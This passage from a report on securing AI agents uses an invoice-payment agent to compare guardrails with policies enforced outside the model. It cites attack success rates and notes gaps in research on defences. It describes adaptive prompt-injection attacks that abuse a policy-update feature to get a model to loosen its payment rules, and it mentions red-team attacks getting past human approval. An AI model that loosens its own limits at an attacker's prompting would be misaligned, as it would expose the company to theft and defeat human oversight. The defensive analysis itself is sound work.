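The simulation assumes that guardrails weaken as an attacker keeps trying, which partly explains why they failed completely. The result for the outside policy is more informative. Even attackers who controlled the model caused no severe harm, although 23.1% of their attacks succeeded in some way. A success rate alone would make this defence look mediocre because it ignores how much harm each attack does. For the invoice agent, it would count a pointless email that costs the company nothing the same as a $4,200 theft.

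Adding the guardrails to the outside policy reduced the attack success rate on a single attempt to 0.3%. But it didn't improve the worst case, and the agent completed 4.5% fewer of its normal tasks. A company with firm limits on payments may reasonably decide that an extra filter isn't worth adding.

Tests with real models are also encouraging. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses Progent, open-source software that enforces a policy outside the agent's model. Progent's developers report that adaptive attacks on agents using GPT-4o succeeded between 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. The attacks targeted a feature that lets a language model update the policy, and the test simulated a user who approved every update. The feature is convenient, but an attacker can use it to get a model to loosen the rules. The invoice agent's company could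 avoid this by letting only an employee change the payment limits.

That employee would still need to read each request properly, given how often Microsoft's red team got past human approval.

### What researchers haven't tested

Researchers test attacks more often than defences. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, found 42 works that evaluate an attack or failure. Only 16 of those also evaluate a defence. Baek and colleagues found that few studies test defences against attackers who adapt, and that there is less evidence on threats that persist over long periods or involve interactions between agents and people. A security team can find many published attacks on an agent's prompts and tools, but much less evidence on whether a control will still work after months of use.

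Nearly all of these measurements also involve an attacker. They give no rate for the split invoice or the misread $1,500, so a company has to test for such errors itself. It could run a few hundred old invoices through the agent in a copy of its payment system and compare the results with what staff paid.

None of these studies compares organisations that use a risk taxonomy or control map with those that don't, so they can't show whether using one leads to fewer incidents. OWASP's incident data can't show this either, since it records what went wrong but not which framework, if any, the organisation followed.

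Such a comparison would be hard to do well. Companies that adopt a taxonomy probably already spend more on security, so they might have fewer incidents anyway. They may also record more of the incidents they do have. If the invoice agent's company adopted Cisco's categories, it would start to log as incidents the split invoices it used to treat as ordinary payments, and its incident count would rise even if the agent behaved no worse. A better study would compare financial losses, or have the same outside testers attack agents at companies with and without a taxonomy.
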